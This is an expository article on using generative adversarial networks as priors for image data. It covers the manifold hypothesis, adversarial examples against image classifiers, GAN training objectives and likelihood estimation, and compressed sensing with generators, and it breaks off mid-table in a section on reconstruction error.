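# Generative adversarial networks as priors for image data, and why defences built on them stayed with small datasets

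## Images, generators and adversarial examples: the background

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a model that learns from a collection of images to produce new images of the same kind. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced it in 2014. It consists of two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes a short list of random numbers, the latent code z, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

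From 2017 on, researchers also used trained generators as priors. A prior is an assumption, made before a particular image comes in, about which images are plausible. A generator trained on faces produces little besides faces, so it contains information about what faces look like. That information can help repair a damaged photograph or remove noise that an attacker has added to one.

### Images as points near a manifold

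A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the image is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is a point in 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 dimensions.

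Nearly all of that space is noise, so filling in the 150,528 numbers at random almost always produces something like the static on an untuned television. The manifold assumption is that natural images lie on or near a thin set with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define a manifold as a smooth object on which d coordinates are enough to describe a position in the neighbourhood of any point. The number d is the intrinsic dimension, and the dimension of the surrounding space is the ambient dimension. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, has intrinsic dimension two and ambient dimension three.

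How good is the assumption for images? Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call it controversial, but they repeat two arguments in its favour. One is the point about static. The other is that a natural image has natural neighbours: a little more contrast or brightness gives another perfectly good photograph, so one can move about without leaving the set. They also tried to measure the dimension. On a d-dimensional surface the number of data points within a distance r grows roughly as r to the power d, so the rate at which neighbours accumulate around an image gives an estimate of d. If Tⱼ(x) is the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at x is

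m(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log( Tₖ(x) / Tⱼ(x) ) ]⁻¹, with the sum running over j = 1, …, k − 1,

and a suitable average over all images gives a figure for the dataset. To check the method, Pope and colleagues had a GAN produce pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, with only 10 numbers in the latent code free to vary. The true dimension could then not exceed 10, and the estimates settled at about 10. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found between 26 and 43, depending on the number of neighbours k.

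These figures are rough. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that the estimator gives values that are too low when data are scarce. But even if the intrinsic dimension were several times higher than estimated, it would still be far below 150,528. The design of current image generators provides more practical evidence. In *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), a network that worked on patches of 768 numbers did well at predicting the clean image, but failed badly at predicting a noisy quantity that can lie anywhere in the 768 dimensions. With small patches of 48 numbers, both versions worked. These results would be expected if clean images occupy only a thin part of the space.

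*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) notes that real images concentrate near the manifold rather than exactly on it. The manifold also probably consists of several separate pieces. One can morph a handwritten 2 into any other 2 by passing only through 2s, but the halfway point between a 2 and an 8 is neither digit. Brown and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class of image and compared them with a single model trained on all the classes using the same amount of computation. The separate models produced better images on datasets of digits, clothes and small colour photographs, but not on a dataset with few images per class. The manifold's estimated dimension also differed between classes.

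### What a generator supplies

A trained generator's range is the set of all images it can produce from its possible latent codes. The GAN that Pope and colleagues used, a version of the large model BigGAN, has a latent code of 128 numbers and produces colour images of 128 × 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers each. Its range therefore has at most 128 dimensions inside a space of 49,152. If training has gone well, the range lies close to the data manifold, so the generator can serve as a practical substitute for the manifold, which nobody can write down.

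Some generative models are explicit, meaning they can compute how probable a given image is, so a user can compare two images by their probabilities. A GAN is an implicit generative model, which produces samples but provides no way to compute their probabilities. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction and builds on the implicit kind. With a GAN, one can still search for the latent code whose image is closest to a given picture and measure the remaining distance. The prior that a GAN provides is therefore geometric, based on how close a picture is to the generator's range rather than on its likelihood.

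### Five datasets

Whether a generator's range follows the data manifold depends heavily on the data. Five collections recur in this field.

*The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) describes MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its makers scaled every digit to a standard size and centred it, which removes a good deal of variation before any learning starts. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, thought MNIST had become too easy, so they made a replacement in the same format from product photographs of the online retailer Zalando. A support vector machine, a standard older type of classifier, got 97.3% of the digits right and 89.7% of the clothes.

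CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of real objects. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes of animals and vehicles, in pictures so small that a person may find them hard to make out. CelebA has larger pictures of many different people, but they all show celebrity faces. According to MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it covers 10,177 people and is labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, where the other datasets have object classes. UCF's catalogue page, *CelebA*, gives the image size as 178 × 218 pixels, but researchers often shrink the images; Ilyas and colleagues reduced them to 64 × 64.

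"ImageNet" usually means the part of the ImageNet collection used for an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The full collection had 14,197,122 images by August 2014. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and encouraged the people checking the labels to accept a picture regardless of clutter, the number of objects or how much of the labelled object was hidden. The competition's 1,000 classes include 120 breeds of dog.

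| Dataset | Images | Format | Numbers per image | Classes | Intrinsic dimension (Pope and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 7–13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | no estimate |
| CelebA | 202,599 | 178 × 218, colour | 116,412 | none (40 attributes) | 9–26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet (competition set) | 1,431,167 | varies; often resized to 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 after resizing | 1,000 | 26–43 |

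The intrinsic dimensions in the last column matter more than the pixel counts. Pope and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that the number of samples needed to learn a manifold grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the ambient dimension. By those results, going from about 13 for MNIST to about 43 for ImageNet would greatly increase the number of samples needed. CelebA images have many more pixels than CIFAR-10 images, but their intrinsic dimension is similar. Despite its size, ImageNet also has only about 1,280 training images per class, against 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and about 6,000 for MNIST, and its classes are more varied.

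### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, though a person would not. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. In the best-known example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, adding a faint pattern to an image changes the classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

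Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual formal version. Take an image x with correct class c. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that the classifier assigns x + δ to some class other than c, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until one has said how to measure the size of δ. Two measures, or norms, dominate:

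- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 8/255 allows every number to move by up to 3% of the full scale, all of them at once.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move one number by half the scale, or move all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.009 each.

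Budgets in different norms are hard to compare. An attacker who changes every number in a CIFAR-10 image by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. On a 224 × 224 colour image, half that ℓ∞ budget gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, because there are more numbers to change.

Neither norm covers all the images that a person would regard as the same picture. Ilyas and colleagues mention attacks that only rotate the image slightly, which can change its pixel values a lot. They propose a broader test, borrowed from law, under which two inputs form an adversarial example if a reasonable person would put them in the same class but the classifier gives significantly different outputs. The definition is appealing, but nobody can compute it, so experiments still use norms.

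An attacker can find δ by computing how the classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, changes with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, runs PGD with 100 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 by default.

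These methods need access to the network's internals. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier and any defence in full. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the classifier's answers. Black-box attacks can still work, since *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with a different number of layers or different training data. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network and use adversarial examples made for it against the original classifier. The white-box case is the better test of a defence, because a defence that works only while it is secret may fail once someone studies it.

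Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker can make any change within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Ten other CIFAR-10 models in *Auto-ART* have robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69% at the same budget. Researchers often use half that budget for ImageNet. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measures robust accuracy at 4/255.

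Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, commonly reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) observes of its own results. Every published robust accuracy is an upper bound, because nobody can try all the perturbations within a budget. Researchers instead run a set of strong attacks and count the images still classified correctly, so a better attack may later lower the figure.

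Ilyas and colleagues suggest that such small changes work because they carry the image away from the manifold of natural images, into regions where the classifier has had no training and its output is unpredictable. Salvatore and colleagues have since found that the images their standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a given class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real images of that class, by the same measure, spread over about 10. A region that large passes close to nearly every photograph, including photographs of other things. This fits the idea that most adversarial examples lie off the manifold, though it doesn't rule out adversarial examples on it.

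If adversarial noise pushes an image off the manifold, a generator whose range follows the manifold could pull it back before the classifier sees it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this defence assuming that the generator had learned the true distribution of the data, and they conceded that an accurate generator was hard to train for rich datasets like ImageNet. This leaves open which datasets have such a generator, and whether having one is enough to protect the classifier.

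## How a GAN learns a distribution it cannot write down

A GAN has to learn the true distribution of the data, meaning which images occur and how often, from samples alone. Its training objective determines how heavily it penalises different mistakes.

### Prescribed and implicit models

*Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) takes the distinction between explicit and implicit models from Diggle and Gratton (1984), and calls explicit models "prescribed". Climate scientists, population geneticists and ecologists often use implicit models because programming a simulation of a process is easier than writing down the probabilities of its outcomes.

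A GAN generates a sample by drawing a latent code z from a simple distribution q(z), such as independent normal variables, and then computing x = G(z).

This procedure does define a distribution over x, and in easy cases we can work out its density. Suppose z is a single number, uniform between 0 and 1, and G(z) = z². The probability that x is at most t is the probability that z is at most √t, which is √t. Differentiating gives a density of 1/(2√t). The same recipe for an image of d numbers is

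p_model(x) = ∂/∂x₁ … ∂/∂x_d ∫ q(z) dz, integrating over all z with G(z) ≤ x,

where G(z) ≤ x means that every number in the generated image is at most the corresponding number in x. When G is a deep network, nobody can work out which codes satisfy that condition. Even with the region in hand, the integral usually has no known solution, and one would still have to differentiate it once for each of the thousands of numbers in the image. There is a convenient shortcut when G is invertible and the code is as long as the image, but a GAN's code is normally much shorter.

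A more basic problem with a short code is that the GAN then has no ordinary density over pixel space, so no amount of computing power could calculate one. A distribution over the points of a line drawn on a sheet of paper has the same problem. The line has no area, so the probability per unit of area is zero off the line and infinite on it. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that if z has fewer dimensions than x, the range of a generator built from the usual network layers has zero volume in pixel space. The proof depends on the structure of the network, because some continuous curves fill a whole square.

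### Training by classification

The way round this is to compare two sets of samples. Mix equal numbers of real and generated images, label the real ones 1 and the generated ones 0, and train a classifier D(x) to output the probability that x is real. Suppose for the moment that both distributions have densities, p_data and p_model, and write r for their ratio p_data/p_model. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible classifier:

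D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x)) = r/(1 + r).

For example, suppose an image has density 0.6 under the data and 0.2 under the model. Then r = 3, so real images of this kind are three times as common in the mixture as generated ones, and the best classifier outputs 3/4 = 0.75. Conversely, an output of 0.75 implies a ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3. A good classifier therefore estimates the ratio of the two densities, even though we can compute neither density.

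In a GAN this classifier is the discriminator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up training as a game over a single quantity, which the discriminator's updates increase and the generator's updates decrease:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average E runs over real images and the second over latent codes. The classifier above is the best one because each image contributes p_data · log D + p_model · log(1 − D), and setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives D = p_data/(p_data + p_model). In the example, 0.6 · log D + 0.2 · log(1 − D) peaks at D = 0.75.

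What does the generator minimise if the discriminator is always the best one? The answer involves the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), which is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p and is zero only if p and q are the same. Let m be the average of the two densities, (p_data + p_model)/2. The best discriminator is then p_data/(2m), so log D = log(p_data/m) − log 2. Likewise log(1 − D) = log(p_model/m) − log 2. Taking the averages,

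V = KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_model‖m) − 2 log 2 = 2 · JSD(p_data, p_model) − log 4.

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, half the sum of the two KL terms. It is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, about 0.693, for distributions that do not overlap. V therefore ranges from −log 4, about −1.386, to 0. At the minimum, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that only a generator that reproduces the data distribution exactly reaches this minimum. They also proved that training converges to it if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and each update changes the distribution p_model directly. Real training meets neither condition. In their experiments, they alternated one discriminator update with one generator update, each on a small batch of samples, and changed the networks' weights rather than p_model directly. Goodfellow later acknowledged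 in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the results depend on convexity and so do not apply to updates of network weights.

Li and Malik (2018) stress in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that the proof uses the true data distribution, whereas training uses a finite set of images. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a finite set of points and any continuous distribution is always log 2, so the objective, taken literally, would give an excellent generator and a useless one the same score. Training presumably works anyway because real discriminators fall well short of the ideal one and cannot pick out each training image individually.

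### When the distributions do not overlap

Even with unlimited data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can stay at log 2. Real images lie near a thin manifold, and generated images lie on another thin set. Two such sets rarely coincide over any stretch. Two curves in a plane typically cross at isolated points or not at all, and shifting one slightly removes any longer overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that in this situation some discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly. The divergence is then exactly log 2, and the KL divergences in both directions are infinite. These values stay the same however close together the two sets lie, even if the generated images look excellent.

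A perfect discriminator is useless for training the generator. The generator's update depends on how the discriminator's output would change if a generated image changed slightly, and the perfect discriminator is flat around almost every image, with a value of 1 near the real ones and 0 near the generated ones. Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the gradient for a discriminator that is close to perfect. If its values and slopes differ from the perfect one's by less than γ in total, the generator's gradient is smaller than M · γ/(1 − γ), where M depends on the generator, so the gradient goes to zero as γ does.

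They checked this on DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN. After 1, 10 or 25 passes through the training data, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were already good. Over 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient shrank by about five orders of magnitude in the best case. Someone training a GAN this way therefore has to stop training the discriminator early enough to leave the generator a gradient, but that gradient is then no longer an accurate guide to the divergence.

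Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen a version of this early in training, when generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with confidence. They suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. If the discriminator's output for a generated image is 0.001, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to D is about 1 in magnitude, while the slope of log D is 1,000. The new objective therefore gives the generator a much stronger signal, and it has the same fixed point as the original.

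The substitute has its own defects. Where densities exist and the discriminator is optimal, Arjovsky and Bottou showed that the new update follows the gradient of

KL(p_model‖p_data) − 2 · JSD(p_model, p_data).

The Jensen–Shannon term now has the wrong sign and pushes the distributions apart. The KL term heavily penalises the generator for producing images that would hardly ever occur in the data, but only slightly penalises it for leaving out images that do occur. This fits the common experience that GANs produce good-looking images with too little variety (mode collapse). The updates also become erratic as the discriminator improves. If its errors behave like independent random noise, the updates have infinite variance. Arjovsky and Bottou conceded that this assumption was too strong, but in the same DCGAN experiment they measured gradients that grew quickly and became noisier.

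### The Wasserstein distance and the gradient penalty

The Jensen–Shannon divergence depends on whether two distributions overlap and ignores how far apart they are. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed replacing it with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

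"Wasserstein GAN" compares the Wasserstein distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence using two parallel lines. Let the real data be points (0, y) in the plane, with y uniform between 0 and 1, and let the generator produce points (θ, y), where θ is its only adjustable parameter. The shortest way to move one line onto the other is to slide every point sideways, so the Wasserstein distance is |θ|. As θ falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, the distance falls with it, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 and drops to 0 only when the lines coincide. Gradient descent can therefore find θ = 0 using the Wasserstein distance but not the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose gradient is zero whenever the lines are apart.

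Nobody can search over all the ways of moving earth between two distributions of images. But there is an equivalent form:

W(p_data, p_model) = max over f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))],

where f ranges over all functions whose slope never exceeds 1 (1-Lipschitz functions). A network called the critic plays the part of f and replaces the discriminator. In the example with θ above zero, the best critic is f(x, y) = −x. Its average is 0 on the real line and −θ on the generated one, so the difference is θ, as it should be. Since this critic has the same slope everywhere, the generator gets an equally useful gradient whether its line is near or far. One can therefore train the critic as thoroughly as one likes, which with an ordinary discriminator would make the gradient vanish.

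The limit on the slope is essential, because otherwise the critic could increase the difference without end by multiplying its output by a larger and larger number. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced it by clipping every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, and themselves described clipping as "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions and that the gradients in deep ones tended to explode or vanish. They added a penalty to the critic's loss instead:

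λ · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²], with λ = 10.

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. The penalty pushes the slope towards exactly 1 because an optimal critic has slope 1 along the lines joining generated points to their real counterparts, as −x does in the example.

To test this, Gulrajani and colleagues picked 200 network designs at random and trained each on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, once with the standard GAN objective and once with the penalised Wasserstein one. They counted a run as successful if its Inception score, which uses an image classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the pictures are, passed a threshold. With a threshold of 5, 147 designs succeeded only with the Wasserstein objective, 42 with both, 11 with neither and none with only the standard objective. With a threshold of 7, 104 succeeded only with the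 Wasserstein objective, and no design passed 9 with either. Where both objectives worked on equivalent designs, image quality was similar, so the main gain was in reliability.

It's less clear that the Wasserstein distance explains the improvement. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) points out that the penalised critic does not necessarily estimate that distance, and that the same penalty improves GANs trained with other losses. Limiting the critic's slope may matter more than which distance it is meant to estimate. Changing the loss does not give the generator a density, so it remains an implicit model.

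### The price of a missed image

Maximum likelihood, the traditional way to fit a prescribed model, chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. The likelihood is a product with one factor per training image, so a model that gives almost no density to even one of them gets a very low score. As Li and Malik put it, a model trained this way is not free to ignore training examples. A GAN can ignore them. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that the generator does not maximise likelihood even with the best possible discriminator.

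Suppose a generator reproduces 90% of the data distribution in the right proportions and never produces any of the remaining 10%. Maximum likelihood amounts to minimising KL(p_data‖p_model), which is infinite here. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.036, a twentieth of its maximum, and KL(p_model‖p_data), which appears in the log D version of training, is about 0.105. A GAN can therefore leave out a tenth of the data and still be close to the optimum of its training objective.

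Maximum likelihood has drawbacks too. It needs a density, which a generator is usually given by adding random noise to its output. Arjovsky and colleagues cite a model for which the best noise level was about 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to spoil the pictures. Maximum likelihood also penalises implausible images only lightly, as long as the real ones have decent density. Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe the resulting trade-off with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which are prescribed models trained to maximise a lower bound on the likelihood. VAEs often produce blurry images but do not suffer from mode collapse. For a defence that has to find a close match for every legitimate input, being unable to generate some images is arguably worse than generating blurry ones.

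### Estimating a likelihood anyway

The standard test of a prescribed model is the likelihood it assigns to held-out data, meaning real images not used in training. A GAN does not provide this likelihood, so Goodfellow and colleagues estimated it by generating many images, placing a small Gaussian bump on each, and treating the sum of the bumps as the model's density. They warned that this kernel estimate works poorly in high dimensions.

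Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, developed a much more accurate estimate and applied it to MNIST digits. They too added Gaussian noise of a fixed variance σ² to the generator's output, which turns the GAN into a prescribed model with density

p_σ(x) = ∫ q(z) · N(x; G(z), σ²) dz.

Here N is the probability density that noise turns G(z) into x. The kernel method estimates the integral by averaging N over random codes, but almost all of these codes give images nowhere near x. Annealed importance sampling starts with codes drawn from q(z) and gradually moves them towards codes that give images close to x, through a series of intermediate distributions proportional to q(z) · N^β. As β rises from 0 to 1, the influence of x grows from none to full. At each step the method records the factor by which the change in β alters the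 current code's weight, and the product of these factors is an unbiased estimate of p_σ(x). Wu and colleagues used 10,000 intermediate distributions and 16 separate runs per image.

They could also check the accuracy. For an image that the model itself generated, the true code is known, and running the procedure backwards from it gives an upper bound to set against the usual lower bound. The bounds differed by about 10 nats for the larger GAN and by less than 2 for the other models. (A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in density.) Wu and colleagues trained GANs and VAEs with the same generator architectures, using codes of 10 or 50 numbers, and got the following average log-likelihoods in nats:

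| Model | Test images | Training images | Test images, kernel estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50-number code | 991 | 1,299 | 351 |
| GAN, 50-number code | 627 | 648 | 300 |
| VAE, 10-number code | 705 | 791 | 409 |
| GAN, 10-number code | 329 | 347 | 260 |

The larger VAE beat the larger GAN by 364 nats. The kernel estimate put the gap at only 51 nats and wrongly ranked the small VAE above the large one. Wu and colleagues also could not tell the two GANs' samples apart by eye, though the GANs' likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. The GANs were not memorising their training data, since they scored nearly as well on test images as on training images, whereas the larger VAE scored about 300 nats worse on the test images.

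The GANs probably did so badly because they missed particular ways of writing digits. When Wu and colleagues looked for codes that would reproduce a given digit, both VAEs matched the training digits almost perfectly, whereas the GANs failed on some of them. The imbalance between digits is a less likely explanation. Although 100 samples from the larger GAN included 37 ones and a single two, producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers its log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats.

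The GANs were trained without the noise and the VAEs with it, which could make the comparison unfair to the GANs. But Wu and colleagues found that choosing a better variance raised the larger GAN's score on validation images from 623 to 703, far too little to close the gap. The noise model still strongly affects the absolute scores. A VAE with a more flexible noise model scored at least 2,200, and such models can gain simply by learning that border pixels are nearly always black. Scores are therefore comparable only between models with the same kind of noise.

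Those were small networks on an easy dataset. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, applied the method to much stronger GANs and compared the results with FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares feature statistics of real and generated images and is better when lower. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, had an FID of 1.88, better than the 2.92 of DDPM++, a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. But StyleGAN-XL's log-likelihood was far worse, at −7.27 bits per pixel value against −2.99. On ImageNet, the log-likelihoods were −7.29 for StyleGAN-XL and −3.4 for another diffusion model. Some of this difference probably comes from the measurement, since the GAN figures are lower bounds and depend on the added Gaussian noise. But FID and log-likelihood can rank models differently even among GANs measured in the same way. A version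 of BigGAN had a much worse FID on CIFAR-10 than StyleGAN-XL, 8.7, but a better log-likelihood, −6.68.

Without a density, a GAN also provides no direct way to measure how plausible an image is. The discriminator does not provide one, because it estimates only the ratio of real to generated images, and after perfect training it would output 1/2 for every image. Friedman and Weiss tried the noise-based density on a StyleGAN-XL trained only on pictures of blue herons. The density was higher for photographs of house numbers and images of a single flat colour than for herons the model had not seen. It was generally higher for images with large flat areas and low contrast.

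Prescribed models, whose likelihoods can be computed exactly, can fail in the same way. Friedman and Weiss cite earlier work in which such models gave higher likelihoods to images from outside their training distribution. Lacking a density is therefore less of a handicap for a GAN in judging single images than it first appears, because models that have one can be just as misleading.

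## Using a generator's range as a prior

Image restoration methods usually express a prior as a penalty R(x) and look for an image x that fits the available measurements and has a low penalty. If the prior is a probability density p, the natural penalty is −log p(x). A GAN does not provide a density, but its range can define a penalty that is zero for every image G(z) the generator can produce and infinite for every other image. This penalty excludes images outside the range but does not rank the images inside it.

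A softer version is possible because the latent code has a known density. For a standard Gaussian code, −log q(z) is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so adding a small penalty λ‖z‖² steers the search towards codes like those the generator received in training.

### Inverting a generator

To use the range, one has to find the image in it that is closest to a given picture x. The usual method is gradient descent on the latent code, with the generator's weights held fixed:

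1. Draw a starting code z at random from the distribution used in training.
2. Generate G(z) and compute the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Compute how that distance changes with each number in z, and move z a small step in the direction that reduces it.
4. Repeat for some hundreds or thousands of steps.
5. Restart from new random codes, and keep the code that gave the smallest distance.

A toy generator shows why restarts matter. Let the code z be a single number and let G(z) = (z, z²), so that the range is a parabola. For the target (0.5, 2), the squared distance (z − 0.5)² + (z² − 2)² has two local minima, one at z ≈ 1.30, where the distance is 0.86, and a worse one at z ≈ −1.13, where it is 1.78. Gradient descent in small steps ends at the worse minimum from any start below about −0.17. With a standard normal starting code this happens 43% of the time, but the chance that ten independent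 starts all end there is about 1 in 4,000. A deep network has far more local minima, and there is no way to list them all.

If the search succeeds, G(z) is the projection of x onto the range, and the remaining distance is the representation error η. This distance overstates η if the search stops at a poor local minimum. A trained encoder network can instead estimate the code in one pass. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) note in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* that encoders are much faster, but optimising the code typically gives a closer match.

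The same search can repair a damaged picture if it applies the same damage to the generated image before comparing the two, as Dimakis explains in *Deep Generative models for Inverse Problems*. If half the pixels are missing, the search compares only the other half. If the picture is blurred, it blurs G(z) too. The generator then supplies whatever the damage removed. This method requires knowing what the damage was. Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2019) found in *MimicGAN* that plain inversion picks the wrong image after an unknown crop, shift or rotation, even a small one. They trained a small second network to imitate the damage while searching for the code.

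### Recovering an image from few measurements

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, gave this procedure a guarantee. In compressed sensing, an unknown image x* consists of n numbers, and an instrument records only m weighted sums of them, with m smaller than n:

y = Ax* + e.

In the equation y = Ax* + e, x* is the unknown image, y holds the measurements, A holds the weights and e is measurement noise. This describes some medical scanners, as well as a camera with a single light sensor behind an array of tiny mirrors. Infinitely many images fit the measurements, so recovery needs a prior. The traditional prior is sparsity, which assumes that nearly all of the image's coefficients are zero in some suitable basis. Lasso is a standard method for finding a sparse solution. Bora and colleagues assumed instead that x* lies near the range of a generator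 G with k latent dimensions, and used gradient descent on the latent vector z to minimise ‖AG(z) − y‖².

This can work only if different images in the range give different measurements. If A recorded only the left half of a picture, for example, two faces that differed only on the right would be indistinguishable. The set-restricted eigenvalue condition makes the requirement precise. For any two images x₁ and x₂ in the range,

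‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − s,

where γ is a positive constant and s is a small allowance. The older condition for sparse signals concerned single vectors. That was enough because the difference of two sparse vectors is itself fairly sparse. As Dimakis points out, the difference of two natural images is not a natural image, so the new condition has to concern differences directly.

The recovery bound then takes four steps:

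- Let x̄ be the image in the range closest to x*, at distance η. A random matrix is very unlikely to more than double the length of a given vector, so the measurements of x̄ miss y by at most 2η + ‖e‖.
- Suppose the search returns an image x̂ whose measurements fit y to within τ of the best possible fit. They then miss y by at most 2η + ‖e‖ + τ.
- The measurements of x̂ and x̄ therefore differ by at most 4η + 2‖e‖ + τ. Both images are in the range, so by the condition they are at most (4η + 2‖e‖ + τ + s)/γ apart.
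- Going from x̄ to x* adds at most η.

With γ = 0.8 and s = 0, the total is 6η + 2.5‖e‖ + 1.25τ. Bora and colleagues state it with rounder constants:

‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ 6η + 3‖e‖ + 2τ.

The three terms are the representation error, the measurement noise and the optimisation error. Taking more measurements does not remove the representation error, because the method can only return images in the generator's range. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will make the optimisation error τ small, but the misfit ‖AG(z) − y‖ that remains after the descent is an upper bound on τ.

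The number of measurements, m, needed to meet the condition can be estimated by covering the generator's range with a finite grid. Suppose the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, and its k-dimensional codes have length at most r. A finite grid of codes can then represent every image in the range to within s, and the logarithm of the grid's size is about k log(4Lr/s). A random matrix approximately preserves the distances between all pairs of grid images if m is proportional to the logarithm of the number of pairs, so m has to grow only as k log(Lr/s). For a network of d layers built from piecewise linear units, Bora and colleagues proved that a number of measurements of order k·d·log n is enough with s = 0, so the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of pixels, n. The theorem does not specify the constant factor, so it cannot be used to calculate the exact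 number of measurements for a particular generator.

### Digits and faces

For MNIST, Bora and colleagues used the generator half of a VAE with k = 20, not a GAN. They ran 10 restarts of 1,000 steps for each test image. With 25 measurements, the VAE's error was as low as Lasso's with 400, but it stopped falling after 100 measurements. Lasso, which can in principle produce any image, did better only with more than 500 measurements of each 784-pixel image.

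The CelebA experiments used a DCGAN with k = 100 and images of 12,288 numbers. With 500 measurements, the DCGAN's reconstructed faces looked reasonable, while Lasso's were quite blurry. The gains again levelled off as measurements were added, and Lasso was better beyond 5,000.

Two further tests point to the cause of the plateau. When the target was itself a generated image, so that η was zero, the method recovered it almost perfectly from very few measurements. When the target was a real test image and the method could see every pixel, a substantial error remained:

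| Dataset | Squared error per pixel value, whole image visible | Squared error per pixel value, few measurements |
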